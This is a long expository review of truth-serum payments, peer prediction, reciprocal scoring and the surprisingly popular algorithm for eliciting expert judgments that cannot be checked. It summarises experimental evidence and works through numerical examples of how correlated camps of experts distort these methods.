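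In a third experiment, 27 people received the payments with no explanation. They too made fewer false claims as the survey went on, and by its last quarter they made fewer than the earlier control group. But they made no vote predictions, and their payments came from fixed scores calculated in the second experiment. One person's payment therefore did not depend on the others' answers, and the fixed scores worked much like an answer key. The experiment shows that people can learn from such payments, but not that a new group would settle on honesty by itself.

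Some false claims persisted under every incentive. In the second experiment, more than half of the truth-serum group said they recognized "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% said they recognized a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. Weaver and Prelec think many of these people sincerely believed the items were real, a mistake that paying for honesty cannot correct.

In a fourth experiment, with 70 people and a bonus of 15 cents per claim, participants who signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum. The experiment had no group with neither the oath nor the truth serum, so the oath may still have helped a little.

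### What the promise of a reward does

Most tests of the truth serum have relied on telling respondents that honest answers earn the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. He argues that these studies test the effect of that assurance, and he counts only the second and third of Weaver and Prelec's experiments as evidence about the scores themselves.

The assurance seems to work in many settings. Morgan Frank and colleagues asked people online to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid extra for heads and high numbers. The assurance reduced exaggeration, and also showing people their running scores made little further difference. But in a study by Aurélien Baillon and two colleagues, truth-serum payments did not change what people reported about their health, well-being and language knowledge. The payments only slightly weakened people's tendency to keep a preselected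 answer.

Two experiments on donations show how much the results can vary. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical and used the truth serum. Each group had fewer than 30 people on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a remaining bias of 20 points. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee had run a similar experiment with students. Lehmann reports that support there was 40% in binding votes and 81% in hypothetical ones, and that the truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, closing only a little over a third of the gap.

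In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec reported using the truth serum to survey academic psychologists about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 psychologists and received 2,155 responses. Respondents reported whether they had engaged in each of ten practices, what share of their colleagues had, and what share of those colleagues would admit it. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers donated to charity instead of paying respondents. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, and gave that group a link to Prelec's 2004 paper.

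In that group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. For presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction, the figures were 35% and 27%. Only these two of the ten differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data were also more common, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but with so few cases this difference could be chance.

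The researchers reasonably interpreted higher admission rates as more honest, since few scientists would confess to misconduct they had not committed. They could not tell how much of the change came from the incentive and how much from the accompanying request for honesty. Lehmann objects on theoretical grounds that the survey's third question presupposes that some respondents will lie, yet the truth serum rewards honesty only if the others are honest. The researchers therefore had no basis for promising that it would reward honesty.

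Later studies have had mixed results. Lehmann reports that Rens van de Schoot and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 and found similar results. Philipp Schoenegger found that the assurance changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Lehmann does not say whether any of these studies were preregistered, which would mean that the researchers publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Preregistered replications would be especially useful here because the effects are small and researchers can choose which of many questions to report.

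### Players who learned to coordinate

The truth-serum experiments gave participants little chance to discover that they could earn more by coordinating. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) gave participants more opportunity to learn this by having them play a peer prediction game over many rounds. They recruited more than 3,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and told them a story about Halloween.

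In the game, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types, which give out two kinds of candy in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which kind they got and pays them based on their claim and the other children's claims. The researchers stressed that any claim was acceptable and showed players the full table of payments. Players were in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims.

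Under one of the paper's payment rules, honest players earn an average of 91 cents, while players who all name the same candy every time earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the candy. Under rules like this, most players ended up coordinating on an uninformative equilibrium. Gao and colleagues also tried rules under which unanimous claims were not an equilibrium or paid much less than honesty. Players then stopped making unanimous claims but did not become honest. Another 411 people played alone, for pay that did not depend on anyone else's claims, and most told the truth consistently.

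So the reports were worse with peer prediction than with no incentive. Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit, because it was simple and players could learn over many rounds. Honesty also took no effort, which favored flat pay. A panel that answers one hard question has less opportunity to learn how to exploit the rule and more need for an incentive. The game also used an original-style peer prediction rule, not one of the later many-question rules designed to make coordinating on uninformative answers unprofitable.

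Lehmann describes more favorable results for some of the newer methods. Goran Radanovic and colleagues used a method related to peer prediction for peer grading in a real class, and another team used it to collect personal data from online workers. Both found a slight but significant improvement in the quality of reports. Peer betting, in which respondents bet on how others will answer, raised effort in the marble experiment described in the first section. In a second study, it raised admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%. But a very similar betting scheme had no effect on honesty in another study, and Lehmann has no explanation for the difference.

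### Predicting a more skilled team

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. An organizer randomly divides forecasters into teams and rewards each team for how close its median forecast comes to another team's. A forecaster who expects the other team to look for the truth should look for it too, because the truth is the best guide to what that team will predict.

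Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with 1,284 people from Prolific, another online recruitment site. According to Lehmann, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups for ten forecasting tasks. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second was paid by a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The second and third groups were both more accurate than the first. The third was slightly but not significantly less accurate than the second, and the two spent about the same time on the questions and consulted about as many sources.

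These are among the best results for any method that works without outcomes, but the experiment did not test reciprocal scoring in its intended form because, as Lehmann notes, participants were predicting superforecasters rather than a team like their own. They may have assumed that superforecasters come very close to the truth, so predicting them may have felt much like predicting the outcome. Experts predicting equally skilled experts have no such reason to treat the other team's median as the truth. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might collude better than online recruits.

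In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The two teams' medians were fairly similar to each other but varied widely from one policy to another. Nobody can observe the true effects, so the study only demonstrates how the method would work in practice. The similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, since the teams were paid to match each other and had read much of the same news.

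Experiments on self-resolving prediction markets raise a similar doubt about what participants believed. Contracts in these markets pay out according to the market's own closing price. In a play-money experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, such markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did. But few participants passed a test on the rules, and Lehmann suspects that many did not realize how their market differed from an ordinary one. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

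### The accuracy tests of 2017

The experiments so far concern what people report. Prelec and colleagues used seven small panels to test whether the surprisingly popular algorithm produces more accurate answers from people's reports than a majority vote does.

| Respondents | Items |
|---|---|
| 51 MIT business students | 50 state capitals |
| 32 Princeton students | The same 50 capitals |
| 33 members of the MIT community | The same 50 capitals |
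| 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 trivia statements |
| 25 dermatologists | 80 images of skin lesions |
| 20 MIT graduate students without art training | 90 artworks |
| 20 art professionals | The same 90 artworks |

The seven studies had 490 items in total, but only 300 were different. Across all 490, the algorithm made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Where respondents had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than picking the side with the higher average confidence, though that last difference was not statistically significant. In all seven studies, the algorithm had the highest Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the truth beyond that expected by chance.

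The gains varied widely by subject. On state capitals, the algorithm made 48% fewer errors than the majority. Each question named the state's largest city, as in "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama", so many resemble the Philadelphia question, which suits the algorithm well.

On trivia, the surprisingly popular answer made only 14% fewer errors than the majority. The researchers had chosen the 80 statements so that the majority in a pilot test was wrong about nearly half of them. If the majority was again wrong about 39, 14% fewer errors means five or six statements. Prelec and colleagues attribute the small gain to the vote predictions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies, and predictions so close to an even split rarely overturn a majority.

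The two professional panels made the judgments most like those an organizer would consult experts about. The dermatologists averaged more than ten years' experience, and each judged 60 images as benign or malignant. The researchers divided them into two groups and showed half the images to only one group or the other, so just 12 or 13 dermatologists saw each of those images. Biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses.

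On the art questions described in the first section, 14 of the 20 professionals chose prices that were significantly related to the real ones, compared with only 5 of the 20 students. In both groups, the algorithm removed the bias toward low prices and distinguished expensive works from cheap ones as well as the best individuals did. This is useful because an organizer without the real prices would not know who the best individuals were.

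Nobody in these studies received truth-serum payments. Respondents in two of the student panels could win bonuses for accurate answers, which an organizer can't offer without an answer key. The studies therefore don't show how the algorithm would perform if respondents wanted to influence the result, or if truth-serum payments, which are meant to prevent this, changed their answers.

### Independent tests of the algorithm

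Lehmann reports that Tom Wilkening and colleagues repeated the 2017 study and found its results robust. But in their own study, the algorithm did not improve significantly on majority voting or confidence-weighted voting. A related method, which gives more weight to people whose own probability differs from the probability they expect others to give, did significantly better than the algorithm.

Tests on American football were less encouraging. Michael Lee and colleagues asked people to predict the results of games and applied the surprisingly popular method to the predictions of respondents who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable". They first reported that the combined predictions were slightly better than those of media experts, but after a correction they were slightly worse. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues repeated the study and found similar results. In three studies of their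 own, the surprisingly popular method was not much better than simpler methods.

Lehmann notes that Rutchick's respondents were barely better than random guessers, so there was little knowledge for any method to extract. Some football fans may be better informed than others, but none has seen the result, whereas some respondents to the Pennsylvania question know that Harrisburg is the capital. The theory gives less reason to expect the algorithm to beat the majority when no minority has decisive evidence.

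A small test that finds no improvement is also weak evidence against the algorithm. Prelec and colleagues simulated tests with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents. The algorithm really was better than majority voting in these simulations, but the difference was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

Methods for numerical estimates also perform less well as the task becomes more realistic. Palley and Soll ask respondents for their own estimate and for the average estimate they expect from others, then correct for the information that respondents share. Lehmann reports that this gave slight but significant improvements over a simple average when online workers estimated a coin's bias from evidence designed to match the theory. The improvement was smaller when students estimated grocery prices, and only about 1% for college basketball games. Later methods of this type have done better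 on general-knowledge questions, but none improves significantly on the simple average for basketball.

Scores from peer prediction may also help an organizer decide which forecasters to rely on. Juntao Wang and colleagues used five such scoring methods to rank forecasters in past data, then combined the forecasts of only the top 10%. All five methods slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. Lehmann is wary of tests on old forecasts, because people who expect to be scored against outcomes may forecast differently from people who don't.

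### An experiment with rankings

Hosseini and colleagues tested their extension of the surprisingly popular algorithm to rankings on 720 Mechanical Turk workers. They wrote 60 questions, 20 each about the populations of countries, the earnings of films and the auction prices of paintings. Each question gave four items to put in order. They collected 20 responses to every question in each of their six formats, or 7,200 in all.

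When the workers chose the top item out of four, they were wrong about 75% of the time, the same as random guessing, and their predictions of other people's answers were about as poor. Combining the votes and predictions still gave significantly fewer errors than using either alone.

The best results came from asking for a full ranking and a full predicted ranking. With this format, the algorithm made fewer errors overall than six standard voting rules, even though those rules had three times as many votes. It also recovered the whole order more accurately than they did in each of the three subjects. Hosseini and colleagues claim an advantage over all six rules in choosing the top item for countries and films, but not for paintings, the hardest subject.

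The more detailed prediction questions took longer to answer, but workers rated the formats as similarly difficult. Asking workers for their own top choice and a prediction of others' ranking gave significantly better results than asking for their own ranking and a prediction of others' top choice, and took about the same effort. An organizer who can ask for only one ranking should therefore probably ask for the predicted one.

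The results may be slightly too favorable to the method. The researchers chose its two parameters using 15 of the questions and set aside the other 45 for testing, but a footnote describes some of the reported errors as averages over all 60. The standard voting rules had no parameters to adjust. The workers also had no financial reason to get the answers right, since they earned 50 cents for finishing and another 50 cents for remembering their own last answer.

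### Whether the methods are ready to use

Lehmann concludes that it is too early to recommend mechanisms of this kind for science, policy or business. He thinks the main obstacle is complexity. A payment can affect behavior only through what respondents believe about it, and most of these payments are too hard to explain. Many studies, including Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, also pay a fixed bonus to the top scorers, which changes the incentives the theory describes. Lehmann remarks at least six times that a study's participants did hardly better than chance.

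Simpler methods have problems too. Peer betting reduced respondents' reported understanding in one study. Choice-matching pairs a question that nobody can check with one that can be scored. It rewards respondents partly for how well others who gave the same answer to the first question did on the second. Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk tried it in Warsaw with questions about paying for solar panels and donating to reforestation. The method assumes that people expect those who are generous toward one cause to be generous toward the other. In a survey, only 54% did, and 25% expected the opposite.

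Weaver and Prelec are more optimistic and consider the truth serum practical for many surveys. Their participants responded to it without understanding the formula, and in the second and third experiments they adjusted to the payments themselves. Weaver and Prelec also suggest ways to reduce the burden, such as asking only a few respondents for vote predictions. Their case is a fair answer to Lehmann when people answer dozens of similar questions and see a score after each one. It is less convincing for a panel of experts who meet once, because they would have to take the organizer's word that honesty pays.

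Lehmann's conclusion is better supported for payments than for the surprisingly popular algorithm. Payments can do harm, as the Halloween game showed, and an organizer who introduces them can't find out what the panel would have reported without them. The algorithm needs only one extra question per item, and the organizer can still count the votes in the usual way. If the two results differ, the organizer has a reason to ask the minority what it knows, but the evidence does not justify accepting the algorithm's answer automatically. Lehmann objects that Prelec and colleagues compared the algorithm only with simple rules, not with the best existing ways of combining probability forecasts.

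### From quiz questions to unanswerable ones

To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, which differ from the questions the methods are meant for. Somebody in a large group usually knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but possibly nobody has decisive evidence about the effect of a policy that no government has tried. In that case, the confident minority may just have an unusual theory.

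Experts may also predict each other's votes less accurately on questions that never resolve. Dermatologists can learn from biopsies and colleagues which lesions people tend to misjudge, and art professionals see what works sell for, so both groups have some basis for predicting how their colleagues will err. When the answer is never revealed, experts know their colleagues' opinions but have no record of which ones were wrong.

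Few of the tests involved professionals. They made up 45 of the 220 respondents in the 2017 studies, and most of the other experiments in this section used students or online workers. Lehmann suggests recruiting from universities and forecasting tournaments instead. The methods may perform better or worse with experts than with laypeople, since experts have more knowledge to elicit but are also more likely to know one another's views and to care about the result.

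In a 2019 study, Zhou and colleagues used the truth serum to score energy specialists' long-term predictions of price changes, which the specialists made by choosing one of several ranges. Lehmann notes that for Australian oil prices, predicting a rise of 11% to 25% or of 51% or more earned a high score, but predicting a rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative one. He takes this as a sign that the method's assumptions had failed, although truth-serum scores need not change smoothly from one range to the next.

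Forecasting whether published experiments will replicate would be a more realistic test, because the respondents can be specialists and none of them knows the answer yet. Lehmann describes a prediction market in which psychologists correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes in a large replication project. Researchers could randomly assign members of a similar panel to truth-serum payments or a flat fee, ask them whether each experiment will replicate and how the other members will vote, and compare both groups' answers with the replication results.

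## What happens when experts split into correlated camps

Experts on a contested question rarely form their views alone. A *camp* is a group of experts whose answers are more alike than independent evidence would make them, because they share teachers, reading or assumptions. Members of a camp tend to be wrong on the same questions. Experts who agree don't necessarily form a camp, since experts with separate evidence often agree because they are all right.

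An organizer can observe shared mistakes only on questions with known answers. When nobody can check the answer, ten experts who agree may be relying on ten separate pieces of evidence or all on the same one, and the organizer can't tell which from their answers.

### What shared errors cost a panel

A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a large panel. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, and γ is the correlation between one expert's being right and another's. The panel's vote share then varies from question to question as much as that of

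n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent experts. This number never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand experts are equivalent to about ten.

Unanimity is also less reassuring when experts' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one question in 20 million. In the simulation, whether an adviser was right depended on a score that combined a random part shared by all advisers with a random part of its own. When the scores had a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong together on about one question in 2,000, and at 0.5, on about one in 70. Disagreement became rarer, with at least two advisers on each side on 63% of questions at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 95% if the advisers were independent.

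A few outsiders can therefore improve a group's judgment more than many additional members of a camp. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) simulates a group of 20 agents with strongly correlated errors and four independent agents. On a scale where a random choice scores 50%, a single agent scored 85%, and a simple voting rule that used all 24 scored only 88%. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues conclude in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others. Suppose, for example, that ten judges all make the same error, with an average squared error of 100. Adding an eleventh who shares that error changes nothing, but adding one with independent errors and an average squared error of 225 lowers the squared error of the group's average to 84.5, even though the new judge is the worst in the group.

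Choosing a more varied panel helps any method. When a panel does contain camps, the methods that use vote predictions behave differently depending on what the camps know about each other and on what influences their votes. The numbers in the next four examples are invented.

### A split that everyone knows

Suppose 60% of economists favor answer A to an old question, 40% favor B, and everyone knows this. Everyone then predicts a 60% vote for A. The information score for A is log(0.6/0.6) = 0, the score for B is also zero, and neither answer is surprisingly popular. The truth serum therefore gives nobody an incentive to answer honestly.

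In practice the algorithm would still usually return an answer, because a panel seldom splits exactly as predicted. If an organizer draws 100 economists at random, A's share will typically land about five percentage points above or below 60%, so the algorithm's answer will be little better than chance.

Ideal respondents with a common prior could not keep disagreeing once they all knew about the split. If the split depended on the truth in a way they all understood, they could infer the truth from it and would agree. When a split persists after everyone has heard about it, either the sizes of the camps are unrelated to the truth, or the experts disagree about what the sizes mean.

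### Camps that misjudge their size

Most experts know less than this about their profession. They talk mainly to people who agree with them and may overestimate how common their own view is. The table shows two panels in which 60% vote for A and only the predictions differ.

| | Camps overestimate themselves | Camps estimate accurately or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A by A voters | 80% | 60% |
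| Prediction for A by B voters | 45% | 40% |
| Average prediction for A | 66% | 52% |
| Actual vote for A | 60% | 60% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | B | A |

The right-hand column's heading overstates the experts' accuracy, because only the A voters are accurate there and the B voters still put A's share 20 points too low. The experts have the same evidence and cast the same votes in both panels. A published survey that showed A voters the true size of their camp could be enough to change the result from B to A. The truth-serum scores also reverse. A scores −0.06 and B scores 0.29 when A voters overestimate their camp, but A scores 0.16 and B scores −0.16 when they judge it correctly.

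The algorithm favors the answer whose popularity the panel underestimates, so a camp has an advantage when it is larger than the panel thinks. A camp that publishes little and rarely appears in the news may win for that reason alone.

The predictions give an organizer a reason to distrust the result, though not to reverse it. In the Philadelphia question, people who knew about Harrisburg also knew that they were in the minority. The B voters in the left-hand column think that they are a 55% majority, so they don't resemble people who know something that most of their colleagues have missed.

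### A shock that moves everyone

A *common shock* is an influence that is unrelated to the truth and moves many respondents' answers in the same direction, such as a persuasive book that most of a profession has read. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be true, and the shock is equally likely to favor either one. Ideal respondents know the four possible vote shares below, but not which one applies.

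| True answer | Shock favors | Vote for A | Average prediction for A | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 66% | A (right) |
| A | B | 30% | 42% | B (wrong) |
| B | A | 70% | 58% | A (wrong) |
| B | B | 10% | 34% | B (right) |

An expert who votes for A gives the four rows probabilities of 45%, 15%, 35% and 5%. She is therefore 60% sure of A and predicts that 70% of her colleagues will vote for it. By the same reasoning, an expert who votes for B predicts that 30% will vote for A. In every row the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer, and it is right half the time.

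A general theorem in *Odds Law* covers this case. As a panel grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that the common shock pushes individual accuracy below one half. Here individual accuracy is 90% when the shock favors the truth and 30% when it doesn't, and the two are equally likely, so the majority's error rate approaches one half. A large panel is therefore less accurate than a single expert, who is right 60% of the time.

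The proof behind the surprisingly popular algorithm fails because the votes are not conditionally independent. Even someone who knew that A was true would learn from one expert's vote which way the shock had gone, and so how the others had probably voted. The size of a majority is also no longer a reliable measure of how likely it is to be right. In simulations with independent signals, Prelec and colleagues found that majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time and that majorities of 55% were little better than chance. In this example, a 90% majority is always right, but a 70% majority is always wrong.

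The truth serum still rewards honesty. An A voter expects an information score of 0.14 if she reports her vote and −0.57 if she lies. The votes are independent once both the truth and the shock are fixed, which is all the truth serum's theorem requires, because the serum scores answers against how the panel votes. Every expert can therefore have a good reason to be honest even when the panel's answer is no better than a coin toss.

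A surprising result shows only that the votes differ from what people expected. *Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) gives an example in which people expect 70% of product reviews to be "good", 26% "so so" and 4% "bad". If 10% are "bad", then "bad" is the surprisingly popular answer whether the rest are 56% "good" and 34% "so so" or 46% "good" and 44% "so so", even though the two patterns correspond to different truths. The method therefore needs a further assumption about how answers depend on the truth.

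### Camps that read the evidence differently

Camps may also start from different priors. The proof behind the surprisingly popular algorithm first shows that the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were wrong, and then that every prediction of its share lies between those two values. The second step fails when camps misjudge their size, and the first can fail when their priors differ.

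Suppose each expert runs a small study that comes out positive 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. One school, with 30% of the experts, knows this. The other school, with 70%, believes the reverse, that positive results are more common when B is true. All the experts vote based on their own results, and they all know how large each school is and how it interprets results.

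If A is true, 80% of the smaller school and 20% of the larger one vote for it, which is 38% of the panel. If A is false, its share rises to 62%, so A gets fewer votes when it is true. All the predictions lie between 38% and 62%, as the second step requires, and when A is true they average 46%. A's actual share of 38% is below that average, so the algorithm returns B, the wrong answer.

In the proof, the first step follows from Bayes' rule applied to one shared set of probabilities. Here the algorithm follows the larger school's reading of the results. If that school had been right about what positive results mean, B would have been true and the votes and predictions would have been the same, so no rule that uses only votes and predictions can distinguish the two situations.

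Camps do less damage when they agree about how to read the evidence and differ only in their starting probabilities. Suppose studies point to the truth 70% of the time, and 60% of the experts start out 80% sure of A, while the rest are 80% sure of B. A study that contradicts an expert's initial view lowers her confidence in it from 80% to 63%, so she still votes for it. The vote is 60 to 40 whichever answer is true, and the organizer again has only a public split. Schoenebeck and Tao suggest asking each expert whether the evidence raised or lowered her confidence in A, which solves this problem. The share who say it raised their confidence is 70% if A is true and 30% if B is, and both camps agree on those figures.

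### Loyalty as a cheap signal

Camps also affect payments for honesty. An expert can give her camp's usual answer without examining the question, so camp membership is a low-effort signal, like the length of a manuscript. Gao and colleagues mainly analyze low-effort signals unrelated to the truth, but their results extend to signals that are partly related to it, as a camp's position may be. Members of a camp can easily settle on the same signal because they already know what their side thinks.

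Suppose experts are paid by Dasgupta and Ghosh's many-question rule and split into two equal camps. Each camp's usual answer is "yes" on half of the questions, and the two camps' answers are unrelated. Two loyal members of the same camp average 50 cents per bonus question, and loyal members of different camps average zero. A loyal expert paired with a randomly chosen colleague therefore averages 25 cents, twice what honest reviewers earned in the manuscript example.

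If the camps instead oppose each other on every question and one has 70% of the experts, loyal members of the larger camp earn 20 cents on average, while those of the smaller camp lose 20 cents on average. The payment then depends on the size of an expert's camp, not on how carefully she works. Many loyal experts are also sincere, since it is often reasonable to trust better-informed colleagues, so no payment for honesty would change their answers.

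### Why every remedy needs an assumption

If the members of each camp think almost alike, two hundred experts in two camps are close to a panel of two. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, Pan, Chen and Kong (2023) studied what an organizer can learn from two experts who each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. They measured how far, in the worst case, the organizer's probability of choosing correctly falls below that of someone who sees both experts' evidence and knows how it is related.

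If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a shortfall below 50 percentage points, whether or not it uses predictions. Always following the same expert gives an equally good guarantee. For example, suppose A is true if two coin tosses match, B is true if they differ, and each expert has seen one toss. The experts' answers and predictions contain no information about whether A or B is true, but someone who had seen both tosses would be certain.

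Predictions help in some cases if the experts' evidence is conditionally independent. Following the expert who better predicted the other's recommendation guarantees a shortfall of at most 33 points, compared with 50 for the best fixed rule without predictions. But choosing at random whenever the experts disagree guarantees a shortfall of at most 25, and predictions can't improve on that unless the experts are alike in certain ways. Even then, Pan and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point. Predictions are more useful when experts state probabilities. In *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Kong (2024) found significant improvements with two forecasters when their signals are conditionally independent and equally informative, or when one knows everything the other knows and more.

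### Allowing for limited correlation

Chen and colleagues replace conditional independence with a weaker condition. Given the truth, each respondent's signal may depend noticeably on the signals of only a limited number of other respondents, and that number must not grow with the panel. A panel of thousands drawn from research groups of ten can meet this condition. The condition fails if one camp makes up 40% of the panel, because the number of experts who think alike then grows with the panel.

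For a question with two possible answers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Each respondent gives a probability for A, and the organizer averages these beliefs.
2. Two respondents with different beliefs also predict that average.
3. The organizer calculates what the average would be if A were true and if B were true.
4. The organizer chooses the answer whose calculated average is closer to the actual one.

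Suppose one expert gives A a probability of 90% and predicts that the experts' average will be 78%, while another gives A 50% and predicts 70%. If u is the average when A is true and v is the average when B is true, then 0.9u + 0.1v = 78% and 0.5u + 0.5v = 70%, so u = 80% and v = 60%. An actual average of 61% is much closer to v, which suggests B, even though the experts on average consider A more likely.

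This procedure also fails under the common shock. In that example, A voters are 60% sure of A and expect an average belief of 54%, while B voters are 40% sure and expect 46%. From these figures, the organizer calculates that the average should be 70% if A is correct and 30% if B is correct. The actual average is 58%, 46%, 54% or 42%, depending on the row of the table, and choosing the answer with the nearer calculated value is wrong half the time. But the actual average always differs from both calculated values by at least 12 points. That shouldn't happen in a large panel that meets the conditions, so an organizer could treat such a gap as a warning.

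A version of the procedure that collects predictions from everyone still works if respondents somewhat misjudge their colleagues. Their average errors for the two possible truths must add up to less than the gap between the true averages, which is 20 points in the example with two experts. The errors must also be unrelated to respondents' own beliefs, and camps that each overestimate their own support violate this condition. This version again assumes full conditional independence. Chen and colleagues write that even limited correlation is a poor assumption for political questions where everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources.

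Their experiment did not test the procedure on camps. It asked 199 participants at the National University of Singapore to judge which of four price ranges each of several digital artworks belonged to. Over 20 artworks, the procedure missed by an average of 1.25 ranges, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average belief. It also placed 12 of the 20 in the correct half of the price scale, while a version of the surprisingly popular method placed 10 correctly. But assigning every artwork to the second-cheapest range would have missed by only 0.85 ranges on average, so the participants probably knew too little for the experiment to be a good test.

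### Correcting for shared information

Palley and Soll's correction for numerical estimates, from *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, compares judges' estimates with their predictions of the average estimate. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) sets out the model behind this correction. In the model, all judges see some shared evidence, and a proportion p of them, called mavens, also have private evidence. Mavens give their private evidence a weight of w and the shared evidence a weight of 1 − w.

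Suppose the shared evidence suggests that a policy would save 100 lives, and the true number is 200. Half of the judges are mavens, and w is one half. Judges without private evidence estimate 100 and predict that the panel's average will be 100. If the mavens' private evidence averages 200, their estimates average 150 and their predictions average 112.5. The panel's average estimate is then 125, and its average prediction is 106.25.

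Private evidence has raised the estimate 18.75 above the prediction, and the correction moves it further up. The *minimal pivot* adds the difference once, which gives 143.75. Rilling's *neutral pivot* adds it twice, which gives 162.5. The best correction adds the difference multiplied by 1/(pw), in this case 4, which gives 200. An organizer who doesn't know p and w can't calculate this correction, but Rilling proves that in a large panel that fits the model, adding up to twice the difference never raises the expected squared error above that of the simple average.

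The model assumes that each maven has separate evidence. If the informed judges form a camp that relies on one study, their errors don't cancel out. Suppose that study wrongly suggests that the policy would save nobody. The informed judges estimate 50, the panel's average estimate is 75, and its average prediction is 87.5. The neutral pivot then lowers the estimate from 75 to 50, further from the true value of 200.

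In experiments with biased coins, the neutral pivot reduced the typical error from 12.8 percentage points to 9.4 when each informed judge had seen a separate set of extra tosses. When all the informed judges had seen the same extra tosses, the error fell from 9.3 to 8.5, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A successor method from *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, which weights judges individually, also did not improve significantly on the simple average when the judges had seen the same tosses.

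In the coin experiments, both estimates and predictions also leaned toward 50%, perhaps because participants shared an assumption that the researchers had not supplied, that coins are fair. According to the online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, the minimal pivot helped less when a coin was strongly biased. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) developed a separate correction for each of three information models, plus the simple version for general use. An organizer facing a real dispute usually doesn't know which model applies.

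### Models with more than one consensus

Another approach is to work out what each camp believes before trying to decide who is right. Anthropologists do something similar when they study a culture's beliefs. In 1988 William Batchelder and Kimball Romney published a statistical model that uses how often members of a group agree to estimate the group's shared answers and each member's knowledge of them. Royce Anders and Batchelder extended this *cultural consensus theory* in 2012 to populations with several sets of shared answers, which they called consensus truths.

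In a simple version for true-or-false questions, a respondent knows her group's answer with probability D and otherwise guesses true or false with equal probability. Two members of the same group, with probabilities D₁ and D₂, then agree with probability (1 + D₁D₂)/2. If both know 80% of the answers, they agree 82% of the time. Members of two groups whose answers coincide on half of the questions agree 50% of the time. Given enough questions, an organizer can use these differences in agreement to sort respondents into groups and estimate each group's answers.

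This can reveal camps that nobody has declared, and show that a panel of fifty contains perhaps three independent points of view. It requires many questions on which the camps differ consistently, which is why Prelec and colleagues distinguish their own method from models of this kind. The model also doesn't show which consensus is correct. D measures how well a respondent knows the group's answers, so someone who correctly rejects the group's false doctrine gets a low D, as an ignorant respondent would.

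### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging methods give more weight to agreement between camps than to agreement within them. Suppose 90% of a 60-member camp and 10% of a 40-member camp accept claim A, while 55% of each camp accept claim B. Claim A has more support overall, 58% against 55%, but a bridging method would rank claim B first.

The best-known example is Community Notes, through which users of the social media platform X add context to posts. Its basic model predicts a user's rating of a note as

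μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the user's tendency to give high ratings, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the model infers from past ratings. The product fᵤfₙ accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The term iₙ is high for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, and the system uses it to decide which notes to show.

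Agreement between camps is good evidence that an answer is right if the camps make independent mistakes. Suppose the majority in each of two camps is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majorities agree 58% of the time and are right in 84% of those cases. If both camps have read the same misleading book and always make the same mistakes, their agreed answer is still right only 70% of the time.

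Bridging also gives no answer when the camps disagree, which happens 42% of the time in this example and is when an organizer most wants help. If one camp is right and can't persuade the other, a bridging method rejects the correct answer or picks a less controversial one.

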